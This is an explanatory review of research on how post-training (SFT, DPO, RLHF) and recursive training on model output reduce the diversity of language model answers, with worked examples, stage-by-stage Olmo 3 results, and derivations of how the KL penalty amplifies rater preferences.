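Kirk and colleagues' result is narrower than its reputation, because they found no meaningful difference in variety between RLHF and SFT for instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. One possible reason is that the instruction models' SFT data came from a single OpenAI model, which may have left them less variety to lose. The comparison also had no base model, so it didn't show how much variety SFT itself had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024)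 examined each stage of the process and found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in different ways, depending on whether one measures next-token probabilities or finished outputs.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 as it stood after every stage of training, so outsiders can see where variety was lost. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each. These were the base model, three stages each of Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, and six "RL-Zero" models, which the Allen Institute made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic to story writing and mostly had 500 prompts each. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only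 the final answers.

The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, measured by the average distance between embeddings.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Measured by the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 different answers on average, while 16 from the finished Think or Instruct model were equivalent to about 1.8.

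Think and Instruct end up with nearly the same variety, but they lose it differently, and Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the data. In SFT, Think imitated answers from only two models, while Instruct learned from a broader collection that included answers from several generations of GPT. Instruct also started SFT from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the base model. That model had already lost 62% of the variety, and training on the broader collection restored some of it. SFT can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it, depending on what the model imitates.

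DPO had a small effect on Think because there was little variety left to remove. It removed about a tenth of what Think still had, and more than a third of what Instruct had. How much variety each stage removes also depends on the task. When Instruct summarised one set of news articles, the average distance between its summaries fell from 0.28 to 0.22 at SFT and then to 0.08 at DPO. When it wrote stories, the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.28 at SFT and then to 0.23 at DPO.

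The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety, but their scores on a set of grade-school mathematics problems had hardly changed either, so the figure doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is harmless. The base model solved 56% of the problems at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61%, and Think solved 93%. The type of reward also made a difference. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of their variety, while those rewarded for programs that passed tests kept 88%.

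Karouzos and colleagues mainly measured what happens to a model that learns from other models, because Olmo 3's recipe used hardly any human feedback. Narrowing clearly doesn't require human raters, but we can't tell from this study how much they add to it. That would take an experiment that varied only the source of the preferences.

Two other explanations for the lost variety, the randomness setting and Think's reasoning before it answers, are less convincing. The researchers used the same fairly low randomness setting for every version, but the base model's recommended setting is higher, so the gap between it and the finished models is probably larger in normal use. Switching off Think's reasoning left variety about the same on most tasks and made accuracy worse, by as much as 32% on geometry. Summaries were an exception. On the news articles, the distance between Think's summaries rose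 from 0.09 to 0.22 without reasoning, but a judge model also rated them far lower, so some of the extra variety was probably bad writing.

### Better stories, but fewer of them

Stories show the trade-off between quality and variety most clearly. The base model's 16 attempts at a story amounted to 6.9 different ones, and either full recipe reduced this to about 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, used as the judge, picked the full recipes' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

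The wording of Think's stories became more varied even as their meanings became more alike. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Checking only for repeated phrases would have suggested that post-training had made the stories more varied. A person reading a single story would notice only that it was better, because the sameness shows up only when people compare the stories they each received.

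### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A fall in variety is harmless when the model has only stopped giving wrong answers, as when a base model gives five different answers to a sum and the trained model gives only the right one. Karouzos and colleagues separate this from real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measure variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones, to see how much of the overall fall also appears among the correct answers.

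Suppose the average distance between a base model's answers is 0.30, or 0.20 counting only the correct ones, and training reduces both to 0.10. Overall variety has fallen by 0.20, and variety among correct answers has fallen by 0.10. Half of the overall loss is therefore real narrowing, and the other half comes from removing mistakes.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, 83% of the loss was real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and less than 10% on HumanEval (another programming test). The HumanEval figure may be too low, because embeddings of ordinary text are not very sensitive to how a program works. Measures designed for code showed that Think's correct programs had become quite similar in structure. The method can't be used for stories or political questions, which have no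 answer key, so nobody knows how much of the large losses there was real narrowing.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only good outputs should count towards diversity. They gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks, which described an input and let the model decide what to do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The researchers counted a program as valid if it ran on all the test inputs without an error and returned something, and counted two programs as the same if they gave the same results. They looked for outputs that were both valid and different, and called this "effective semantic diversity".

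By this standard, models trained on preferences were more varied than both base models and SFT models. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, and those 8 do 7 different things. Its score is 7/32, or 22%. If a preference-trained model writes 28 valid programs out of 32 and they do 14 different things, it scores 44%, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates among the valid programs of preference-trained models, but these models wrote so many more valid programs that they still scored higher.

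They found the same pattern in creative writing, though there it depends more on how they chose to weigh quality. The score for two stories is the quality of one, times the quality of the other, times how different they are. If the quality of both rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that alone multiplies the score by 3.2, so the stories could lose more than two thirds of their variety before the score fell below where it started. The code score, oddly, counts a working program and a broken one as a varied pair when comparing models.

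This finding is compatible with the results for Olmo 3. Someone who asks for ten programs and uses whichever ones run is better off with the preference-trained model. The duplicates matter more if the base model's outputs were already mostly usable, or if thousands of people each take one output.

### Different companies, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much variety a user gains by switching to another company's model. They chose 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with ChatGPT, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 between the American GPT-4o and the Chinese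 DeepSeek-V3. Both of these models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto word for word.

A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme beside the 0.1 to 0.2 found for random pairs of answers to different requests, partly because two answers to the same request are bound to share a topic, a length and a tone. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, picked out pairs of answers in the original team's data that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Answers from the least similar models in the original study were therefore no more alike than two answers expressing different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as only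 a guide to the scale.

Even so, part of the effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, and the original study's pairs did so two to three times as often.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to. In responses from 43 models, which the original team shared with them, 90% used the river and only 3% used anything to do with weaving. In their own test of 15 more recent models, 81% used the river. The answers don't form two groups as the plot suggested, and are if anything more concentrated. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

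People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would make that comparison if they got the same request as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the participants' answers. Models from different companies often give similar answers, but without a human baseline we can't say how much less varied those answers are than people's.

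These results also don't show that post-training is responsible. Jiang and colleagues compared finished models, which may resemble one another because they were trained on shared web text, each other's output or similar preference data. They also found that reward models agreed less well with human ratings, collected from 25 people per answer, when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one answer well above another that people like just as much, and training would then favour the higher-scoring answer.

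### Can a prompt bring the other answers back?

Losing variety would matter less if users could get it back by asking. For example, a model that suggests meat dishes by default does a vegan no harm if it switches when she says she is vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models can still adapt to users in this way when training favours one point of view.

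They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each of two actions reflects a cultural value. A question might set individual freedom against loyalty to the group. For each of six such contrasts, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama. At several points in training, they asked new questions, first neutrally and then with an explicit instruction to answer according to one side or the other.

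As intended, SFT made models take the trained side in almost all their neutral answers, well before they had gone through the training questions once. But all three methods also made the models worse at following an instruction to take the opposing side, which they had been good at before. Longer training and a weaker KL penalty made this worse. The decline also occurred on topics left out of the training, such as work and family, and when models answered in their own words, though later in training. For a while, some models could no longer pick the opposing option but could still argue for it.

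When Dierking and colleagues asked which of the two actions expressed a given value, the models usually failed on the same questions where they had failed to follow the instruction. They seem to have become worse at recognizing what the other side would choose, and were mostly not refusing to choose it. Further training on these recognition questions restored much of the lost ability and mostly didn't change the neutral answers, so a developer may be able to keep a strong default while the model can still recognize other views.

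In this experiment, every question pushed the model in the same direction, and the standard training labels never conflicted. Commercial post-training mixes many aims and many raters' opinions, so the damage there is probably milder. But the experiment shows that a model's neutral answers don't indicate how well it can still represent another view.

### Where sameness is welcome

A model should answer many questions the same way every time, such as whether a customer should return her lamp, what dose of a drug to take or when taxes are due. Variety is useful when a request has no single best answer, as with a story, a list of names for a new business or an opinion on a disputed question. Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of real open-ended requests and found that 58% involved creative writing and 15% brainstorming. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, Olmo 3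 Think lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, more than its average loss over all tasks.

A lack of variety can hurt a model's results even when only one answer is right. Developers often have a model solve a problem several times and take the most common answer, which helps only if the attempts fail in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off, that each solved about 49% of algebra problems at the first attempt. Voting among 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's score by 15% and Think's by 7%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's. On questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

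A model meant to reflect what people think or do should vary its answers as much as people do. Skobelev and colleagues measure this variety with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options, their collision probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. A model that splits its answers 90%, 5% and 5% has a collision probability of about 0.82, so two of its answers match about twice as often as two people's answers do.

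On questions from three large social surveys, three of four post-trained models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Post-training therefore doesn't always leave a model too uniform. Ordinary SFT on enough real survey answers brought all four models close to the human level of variety.

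## Why does training on preferences narrow what a model says?

Preference training narrows a model's output mainly because the usual method turns a small difference in people's preferences into a huge difference in how often the model gives each answer. Output also narrows because raters favour text that sounds familiar, and because answers that were already common get more chances to earn a reward. Developers use the KL penalty partly to preserve variety, but at its usual strength it is too weak to stop even a mild majority preference from dominating the output.

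### From 60% of raters to 98% of emails

A few lines of algebra show why the exact solution that Shapira and colleagues used to study sycophancy is the best possible result of RLHF. For a single request, the objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Call the exact solution π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

As before, Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels out and leaves

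β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the model. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when the model's probabilities are exactly π*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes RLHF as matching a target. If the target has little variety, better training brings the model closer to it.

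Suppose the shop's starting model writes brisk and warm emails equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the brisk ones. The Bradley–Terry formula gives brisk emails an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5 or about 0.405 points. With β at 0.1, the odds of a brisk email become

exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

About 98% of the emails to customers are now brisk, although 40% of raters preferred a warm one.

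Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule as their Proposition 3.1. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, then both RLHF and DPO lead to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". At a β of 0.1, training raises the raters' preferences to the tenth power, and at 0.01 to the hundredth. Slocum and colleagues say developers typically choose a β between those two values. The table applies their formula to two answers that start out equally likely, and shows how often the trained model gives the more popular one.

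| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Small preferences also add up within one answer. Suppose an email involves ten independent choices, such as whether to open with an apology or use bullet points, and raters split 60 to 40 on each. If the model makes each choice at random before training, about 0.1% of its emails will match the majority's preference on all ten. After training with β at 0.1, about 84% will.

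Training usually stops well short of this target. DPO removed more than a third of the variety that Olmo 3 Instruct still had, a large loss but far from total. The formula shows which way training pushes the model and how strongly.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this

Researchers used to see the KL penalty as the solution to this narrowing. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) compared training with the penalty to updating a belief, where the starting model is the initial belief about what to write and the rewards are new evidence. They argued that this is why RLHF can keep the fluency and variety of the original model.

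In the belief-updating picture, a small β causes problems because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. The raters' 60 to 40 split counts once when β is 1 but ten times when β is 0.1, as if ten separate groups of raters had each produced the same split.

Formally, the penalty does prevent total collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best solution gives some probability to every answer the starting model could have produced. But that probability can be extremely small. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as common, the better answer ends up about 10^43 times as likely as the other, so in practice users will never see the other one.

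Even when the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the starting model is nearly seven times as likely to give an answer worth 0.75 points as one worth 1 point. The two become equally likely when β is about 0.13. If we count only these two answers, their formula gives the better one 20% of the output with β at 0.5, 65% at 0.1 and practically all of it at 0.01. The better answer keeps at least its starting share of about 13% however large β is, so only a small β nearly eliminates one of the two answers.

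Developers have a good reason to keep β small, because a small β also removes bad answers. Suppose a draft with an invented refund policy starts out as likely as a correct one, and raters prefer the correct one 90% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model would still write the invented policy in one email out of ten, and with β at 0.1, in fewer than one in a billion. The formula treats a preference for truth and a preference for brisk prose the same way, so a penalty weak enough to remove the invented policy also removes most of the warm emails.

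### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, so a split between two groups can produce the same scores as a mild preference that everyone shares. Suppose that in one town 60% of customers always prefer brisk emails and 40% always prefer warm ones. In another, every customer slightly prefers brisk emails and picks them 60% of the time. Brisk emails win 60% of the choices in both towns, so the scores are the same. Sending everyone a brisk email would suit the second town quite well, but in the first it would disappoint the same 40% of customers every time.

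Real raters disagree often enough for this to matter. Korbak and colleagues note that raters agreed with one another 68% of the time in OpenAI's summarisation work and 72% of the time for InstructGPT. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for some of their experiments.

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. Raising the minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, education and job training 20%, a universal basic income 15% and tax cuts for the wealthy 10%. Their formula extends to several answers if the preferences follow a generalised version of the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 0.1, a model that started out giving all four answers equally often would then recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language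 Models with RLHF*, a 2024 analysis of the same problem, calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

However, some disagreement is just error. If raters choose the wrong answer to a sum 20% of the time, a model should not give that answer 20% of the time. Exaggerating the majority's choice corrects such mistakes, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues say that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF is probably this kind of noise, and suggest that this is one reason their models got worse when they pushed for much more variety. A single score doesn't separate error from taste, so the developer can't correct the errors without also suppressing differences in taste.

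### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people consistently prefer typical text, meaning text that a base model would be likely to write. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and that easy-to-read text seems truer and better to them. If raters share these tendencies, their choices will push a model towards what it already writes most often.

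To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same request that had equal correctness scores. The 6,874 pairs came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues measured how typical each answer was by the average log-probability that a base model assigned to its tokens, then checked whether the more typical answer in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

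The more typical answer was more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair, whichever of two base models was used to measure typicality. Each one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's typicality advantage over the other multiplied its odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. Going from one standard deviation below the average advantage to one above it raised the chance of that rating by 17 to 19 percentage points, roughly from 41% to 59%. The effect remained in an analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for differences in correctness.

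They explain the consequences by splitting the reward into the answer's real usefulness and a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that is the same for every answer to a request, which makes no difference to the result.) Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

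If several answers are equally useful, as is often the case in creative writing, only the first factor differs between them. Any positive α makes that factor's exponent greater than 1, so typical answers become even more likely. With an exponent of 2, for example, a 60 to 40 split between two equally good jokes becomes 69 to 31.

Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 to 0.65, but those numbers can't be used directly in the exponent because they are based on the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The odds are safer to use. A typicality advantage one standard deviation larger multiplies the raters' odds by 1.42, which multiplies the model's odds by 1.42^10, or about 33, when β is 0.1.

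The evidence that raters favour typical text is fairly strong, but it's less clear that this is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in how clear, complete or well organised they are, and the test didn't control for these qualities, so raters may have had good reasons for some of their choices. In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more typical answer about 52% to 62% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues could not control for correctness in those datasets. GPT-4 had labelled one of them, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the pattern.

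### Common answers get more chances

A model can also lose variety when two equally good answers receive the same reward. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons. The paper studies tasks where a program marks answers right or wrong, but the first reason also applies to human feedback, because people can judge only the drafts they see.

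Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 30% of its attempts, by a rare but equally correct method in 3%, and fails in the rest. For simplicity, each method counts as a single answer. If developers sample ten attempts, the common method has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, and the rare one has a 26% chance. When the rare method doesn't appear, only the common one earns a reward. With β at 0.5, the exact solution then raises the common method to 76% of attempts and cuts the rare one to 1%. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They state in Proposition 3.1 that, of two correct answers, the one that started out more common is at least as likely to gain probability as the other.

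The paper's Proposition 3.2 covers the case where every correct answer earns its reward. Each correct answer then gains probability in proportion to what it had before, an effect called reinforcement bias. In the example, the common method rises from 30% to 71% and the rare one from 3% to 7%, so the common method is still ten times as likely. Reinforcement bias therefore doesn't reduce variety among the correct answers, at least in the exact solution, and the harm comes instead from rare correct answers missing their rewards.

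The route that training takes may do further damage. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse idealised training without a KL penalty. They show that the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, i and j, changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the model's current average reward. In the example, both methods earn 1 point and the average is 0.33, so a is 0.67 for both. But the common method's push is 0.30 × 0.67, or 0.20, and the rare one's is only 0.02. The common method pulls further ahead, although the two have the same reward. The drift slows down as failures become rare, because the average reward gets closer to 1. A KL penalty works against the drift but doesn't remove its source.

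An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. The exact solution would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. They repeated the training with several values of β and different random seeds, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured. The exact solution can't explain this unless the starting model hardly ever wrote 2, so the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe probably contributed.

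### Is the wrong kind of penalty to blame?

Training may also narrow what a model says because of the direction in which the objective measures KL divergence. KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the model and π* is the target, is large when the model gives answers that the target rarely gives, but it penalizes the model less for leaving out some of the target's answers. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that this causes reinforcement learning to concentrate the model's output on a few of the target's likely answers at the expense of the rest.

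GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the direction of the KL divergence matters mostly when a model is too simple to match the target. A model that can represent only one peak can't match a target with two, but a flexible model can match both whichever way the divergence is measured. They therefore attributed the loss of variety to targets that have only one peak. Their models still lost variety when they reversed the direction of the KL penalty.

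The disagreement therefore depends on how closely a real language model can match its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case where it can't, for tasks with right and wrong answers. The ideal target would be the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in the same proportions. If the model can't reproduce that exactly, training has to trade correctness against closeness to the starting model, and a small β gives correctness far more weight.

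A starting model might spread its output evenly over 20,000 answers, 99% of them correct. If it instead gave one correct answer every time, its KL divergence from the starting model would be ln 20,000, or about 9.9. With β at 0.001, the penalty would be 0.0099 points, while the extra percentage point of correct answers would add 0.01 to the reward. So if the model can't remove the wrong answers in any other way, it scores higher by repeating a single answer than by keeping all 20,000. This partly supports both sides, since the collapse requires both a weak penalty and a model that can't reach its target.

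### What would a perfect algorithm change?

Some of this narrowing comes from faults in the algorithm. Rare answers can miss out on rewards, the model can drift towards whichever of two equally good answers it happened to write more often, and the reward model gives each answer a single score even though people have different tastes. If a perfect algorithm found every good answer, kept track of who disagreed, and used each answer as often as people's preferences justify, only the raters' own preferences would still narrow the output.

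How much training exaggerates majority tastes depends on β. With β at 1, the raters' 60 to 40 preference for brisk emails would lead the model to write brisk emails 60% of the time. That is slightly less varied than the starting model's even split, but it matches the raters' preferences.

Raising β to 1 would not remove the preference for familiar text, because that preference is already in the human comparisons. Zhang and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward model would learn it. But it would reduce variety much less. The typicality advantage that multiplies an answer's odds by about 33 when β is 0.1 would multiply them by only 1.42 when β is 1. By these estimates, people prefer typical text only mildly, and the usual training settings greatly amplify that preference.

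### Imitation can narrow a model too

Preferences can't be the whole explanation, since Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety during SFT, before any training on preferences. Imitation doesn't have to reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between a model's collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) and that of the data it imitates can be no larger than

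√KL(data ‖ model)

A model that fits its examples closely writes text about as varied as those examples. With too few examples, its writing can be either less varied or more varied than the data, depending on what the model was like before training.

Think's examples came mostly from two models, so learning to imitate them well meant becoming about as uniform as they were. Other developers had already trained both models with reinforcement learning, and some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost during SFT may have first been lost there. If the shop trained its model on emails that fifty employees had written themselves, imitation would push it towards the variety of fifty people's writing, but if the employees had all sent drafts from the same model, it would learn that model's habits.

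## What happens when each model learns from the selected output of the last?

When people choose which outputs the next model learns from, each generation produces more of what they like, and everything else gets rarer until it disappears. When nobody chooses, rare material still disappears, but by chance, and the output also gets worse. Adding human-written data in every generation prevents complete collapse in both cases. As little as 1% can keep random errors from building up, but that amount barely counters a preference that people share.

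### When nobody chooses

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models trained on their predecessors' output without any selection. They describe model collapse in two stages. At first, a model loses the rare parts of what people wrote. Later, its output has little in common with the original text and usually varies much less.

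Models lose variety mainly because every training set is a limited sample. Suppose one in a hundred of the shop's replies offers to send a new lamp before Friday, and the next model learns from 100 replies that the current model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the offer. In the simplest version of the theory, a model writes only what appeared in its training set, so the offer never comes back. Common replies can disappear the same way, but more slowly. After enough rounds only one reply is left, and each reply's chance of being that one equals its share at the start.

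Two other errors add to this. A model may be too simple to represent its training data, and the training procedure may not find the best fit even if the model could represent the data. A larger sample doesn't remove either error.

The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 34 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. They trained each later generation on continuations written by the previous one. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original articles, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

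Later generations wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have written. The output therefore became more ordinary and also contained more mistakes. It was probably more ordinary partly because the models searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. But *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that earlier work also found that repeated training on model-written text makes vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning less varied.

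### Does keeping the old text solve the problem?

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore trained each generation on the original human data plus everything that earlier models had produced. The error then no longer grew without limit. But the human share of the data still shrinks. If each generation adds as much text as people originally wrote, human text makes up a tenth of the total after nine generations and a hundredth after 99.

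By 2026, researchers largely agreed that training models only on model output leads to collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that this is inevitable, and that collapse typically takes just a few generations when too little fresh human data is added. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple model that fits a bell curve, that replacing all the real data forces a collapse. Its lower bound on the damage depends on the squared number of generations divided by the sample size, so quadrupling the sample only doubles the number of generations it takes to reach the same bound. Keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

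How much harm remains after that is still disputed. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which synthetic data making up as little as 0.1% of the training data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, and the harm can be greater in larger models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating data can still leave the final model worse than one trained on human data alone.

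These findings are compatible. A little human data can stop errors from growing with each generation, even if a little model-written data can still limit how good any one generation gets. Developers who want to avoid disaster can therefore be fairly relaxed about model-written data, though it is more of a concern for those who want the next model to be much better than the last.

### Can choosing repair the loop?

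All of these results concern unselected output, and Gerstgrasser's team left human filtering to future work. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue that feedback can prevent model collapse, because judging output is easier than writing it. The feedback they considered was either removing wrong outputs or picking the best of several attempts.

Researchers worked out when a simple model that sorts points into categories can reach the best possible performance by training on selected synthetic data, as the amount of data grows. They also tested selection on news summaries written by language models and found that it could prevent collapse there too.

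Collapse here means a drop in performance. Selection can prevent that drop while variety keeps falling, because nobody can pick a reply that no longer appears among the drafts.

### Pick one, retrain, repeat

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when each model is trained on selected output from the last. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the picture they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged ones. A new model trained on JourneyDB is therefore trained on users' choices, even if those users only wanted a nice picture.

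Each round of the loop has three steps. The current model produces K outputs. A person picks one of them, with a probability that follows the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two options to K. The next model then learns to imitate the picks. If it does so perfectly, its probability of producing output x is

p_next(x) = p(x) · H(x)

H(x) = E[K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(x_i)))]

where p is the current model, r is the score that stands for people's taste, the sum runs over the other K − 1 outputs, and E is the average over what those outputs might be. H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against random competitors. An average contender wins one time in K, so its H is 1 and it neither gains nor loses. An output that always won would have an H of K. No output can therefore become more than K times as likely in one round, which is the limit that applied when the shop employee was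 choosing among four drafts.

If K is very large, the competitors average out and H(x) becomes exp(r(x)) divided by its average over the current model's outputs. Each round then multiplies an output's odds by the same factor again, and after t rounds the model is

p_t(x) = p_0(x) · exp(t · r(x)) / Z

After t rounds of people picking their favourites from a very large selection, the model matches the exact solution of RLHF with β equal to 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one perfect RLHF run with β at 0.1. But the loop needs no reward model or KL penalty, and each new model trains only on the selected outputs.

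Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average reward rises in every round, at a speed that depends on how much the outputs still differ in quality:

increase in E[exp(r)] ≥ ((K − 1) / K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

Var is the variance and r* is the highest score the starting model can reach. The average can't rise above r*, so the variance must shrink to zero, and eventually all outputs score r*.

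If fifty different emails are exactly tied for the best score, all fifty remain in their original proportions. An email that people like only slightly less becomes a little rarer in every round and eventually disappears.

### Ten rounds at the shop

Suppose the shop's model writes brisk and warm emails equally often, and people prefer the brisk one in 60% of direct comparisons. The shop trains each new model only on the emails that people picked.

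When there are many drafts to choose from, each round multiplies the odds of a brisk email by 1.5. After ten rounds, 98% of the emails are brisk, the same share as after RLHF with β = 0.1.

With two drafts the change is slower, because the person often gets two emails of the same style and her choice then makes no difference to the balance. If p is the current share of brisk emails, both drafts are brisk with probability p². One of each turns up with probability 2p(1 − p), and the brisk one wins 60% of those choices. The next model's share is therefore

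p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The table shows the share of brisk emails after different numbers of rounds. In the last column, two thirds of each round's training data is a fixed sample of human-written emails, half brisk and half warm, and the other third is emails picked from pairs.

| Rounds | Many drafts | Pairs | Pairs, plus two thirds human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 51.7% |
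| 2 | 69% | 60% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 52.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 52.5% |

Offering fewer drafts to choose from only delays the outcome. Adding human data in every round changes it, because that data always has the same even mixture and pulls the model back toward it. The share of preferred drafts then settles where this pull balances the effect of selection.

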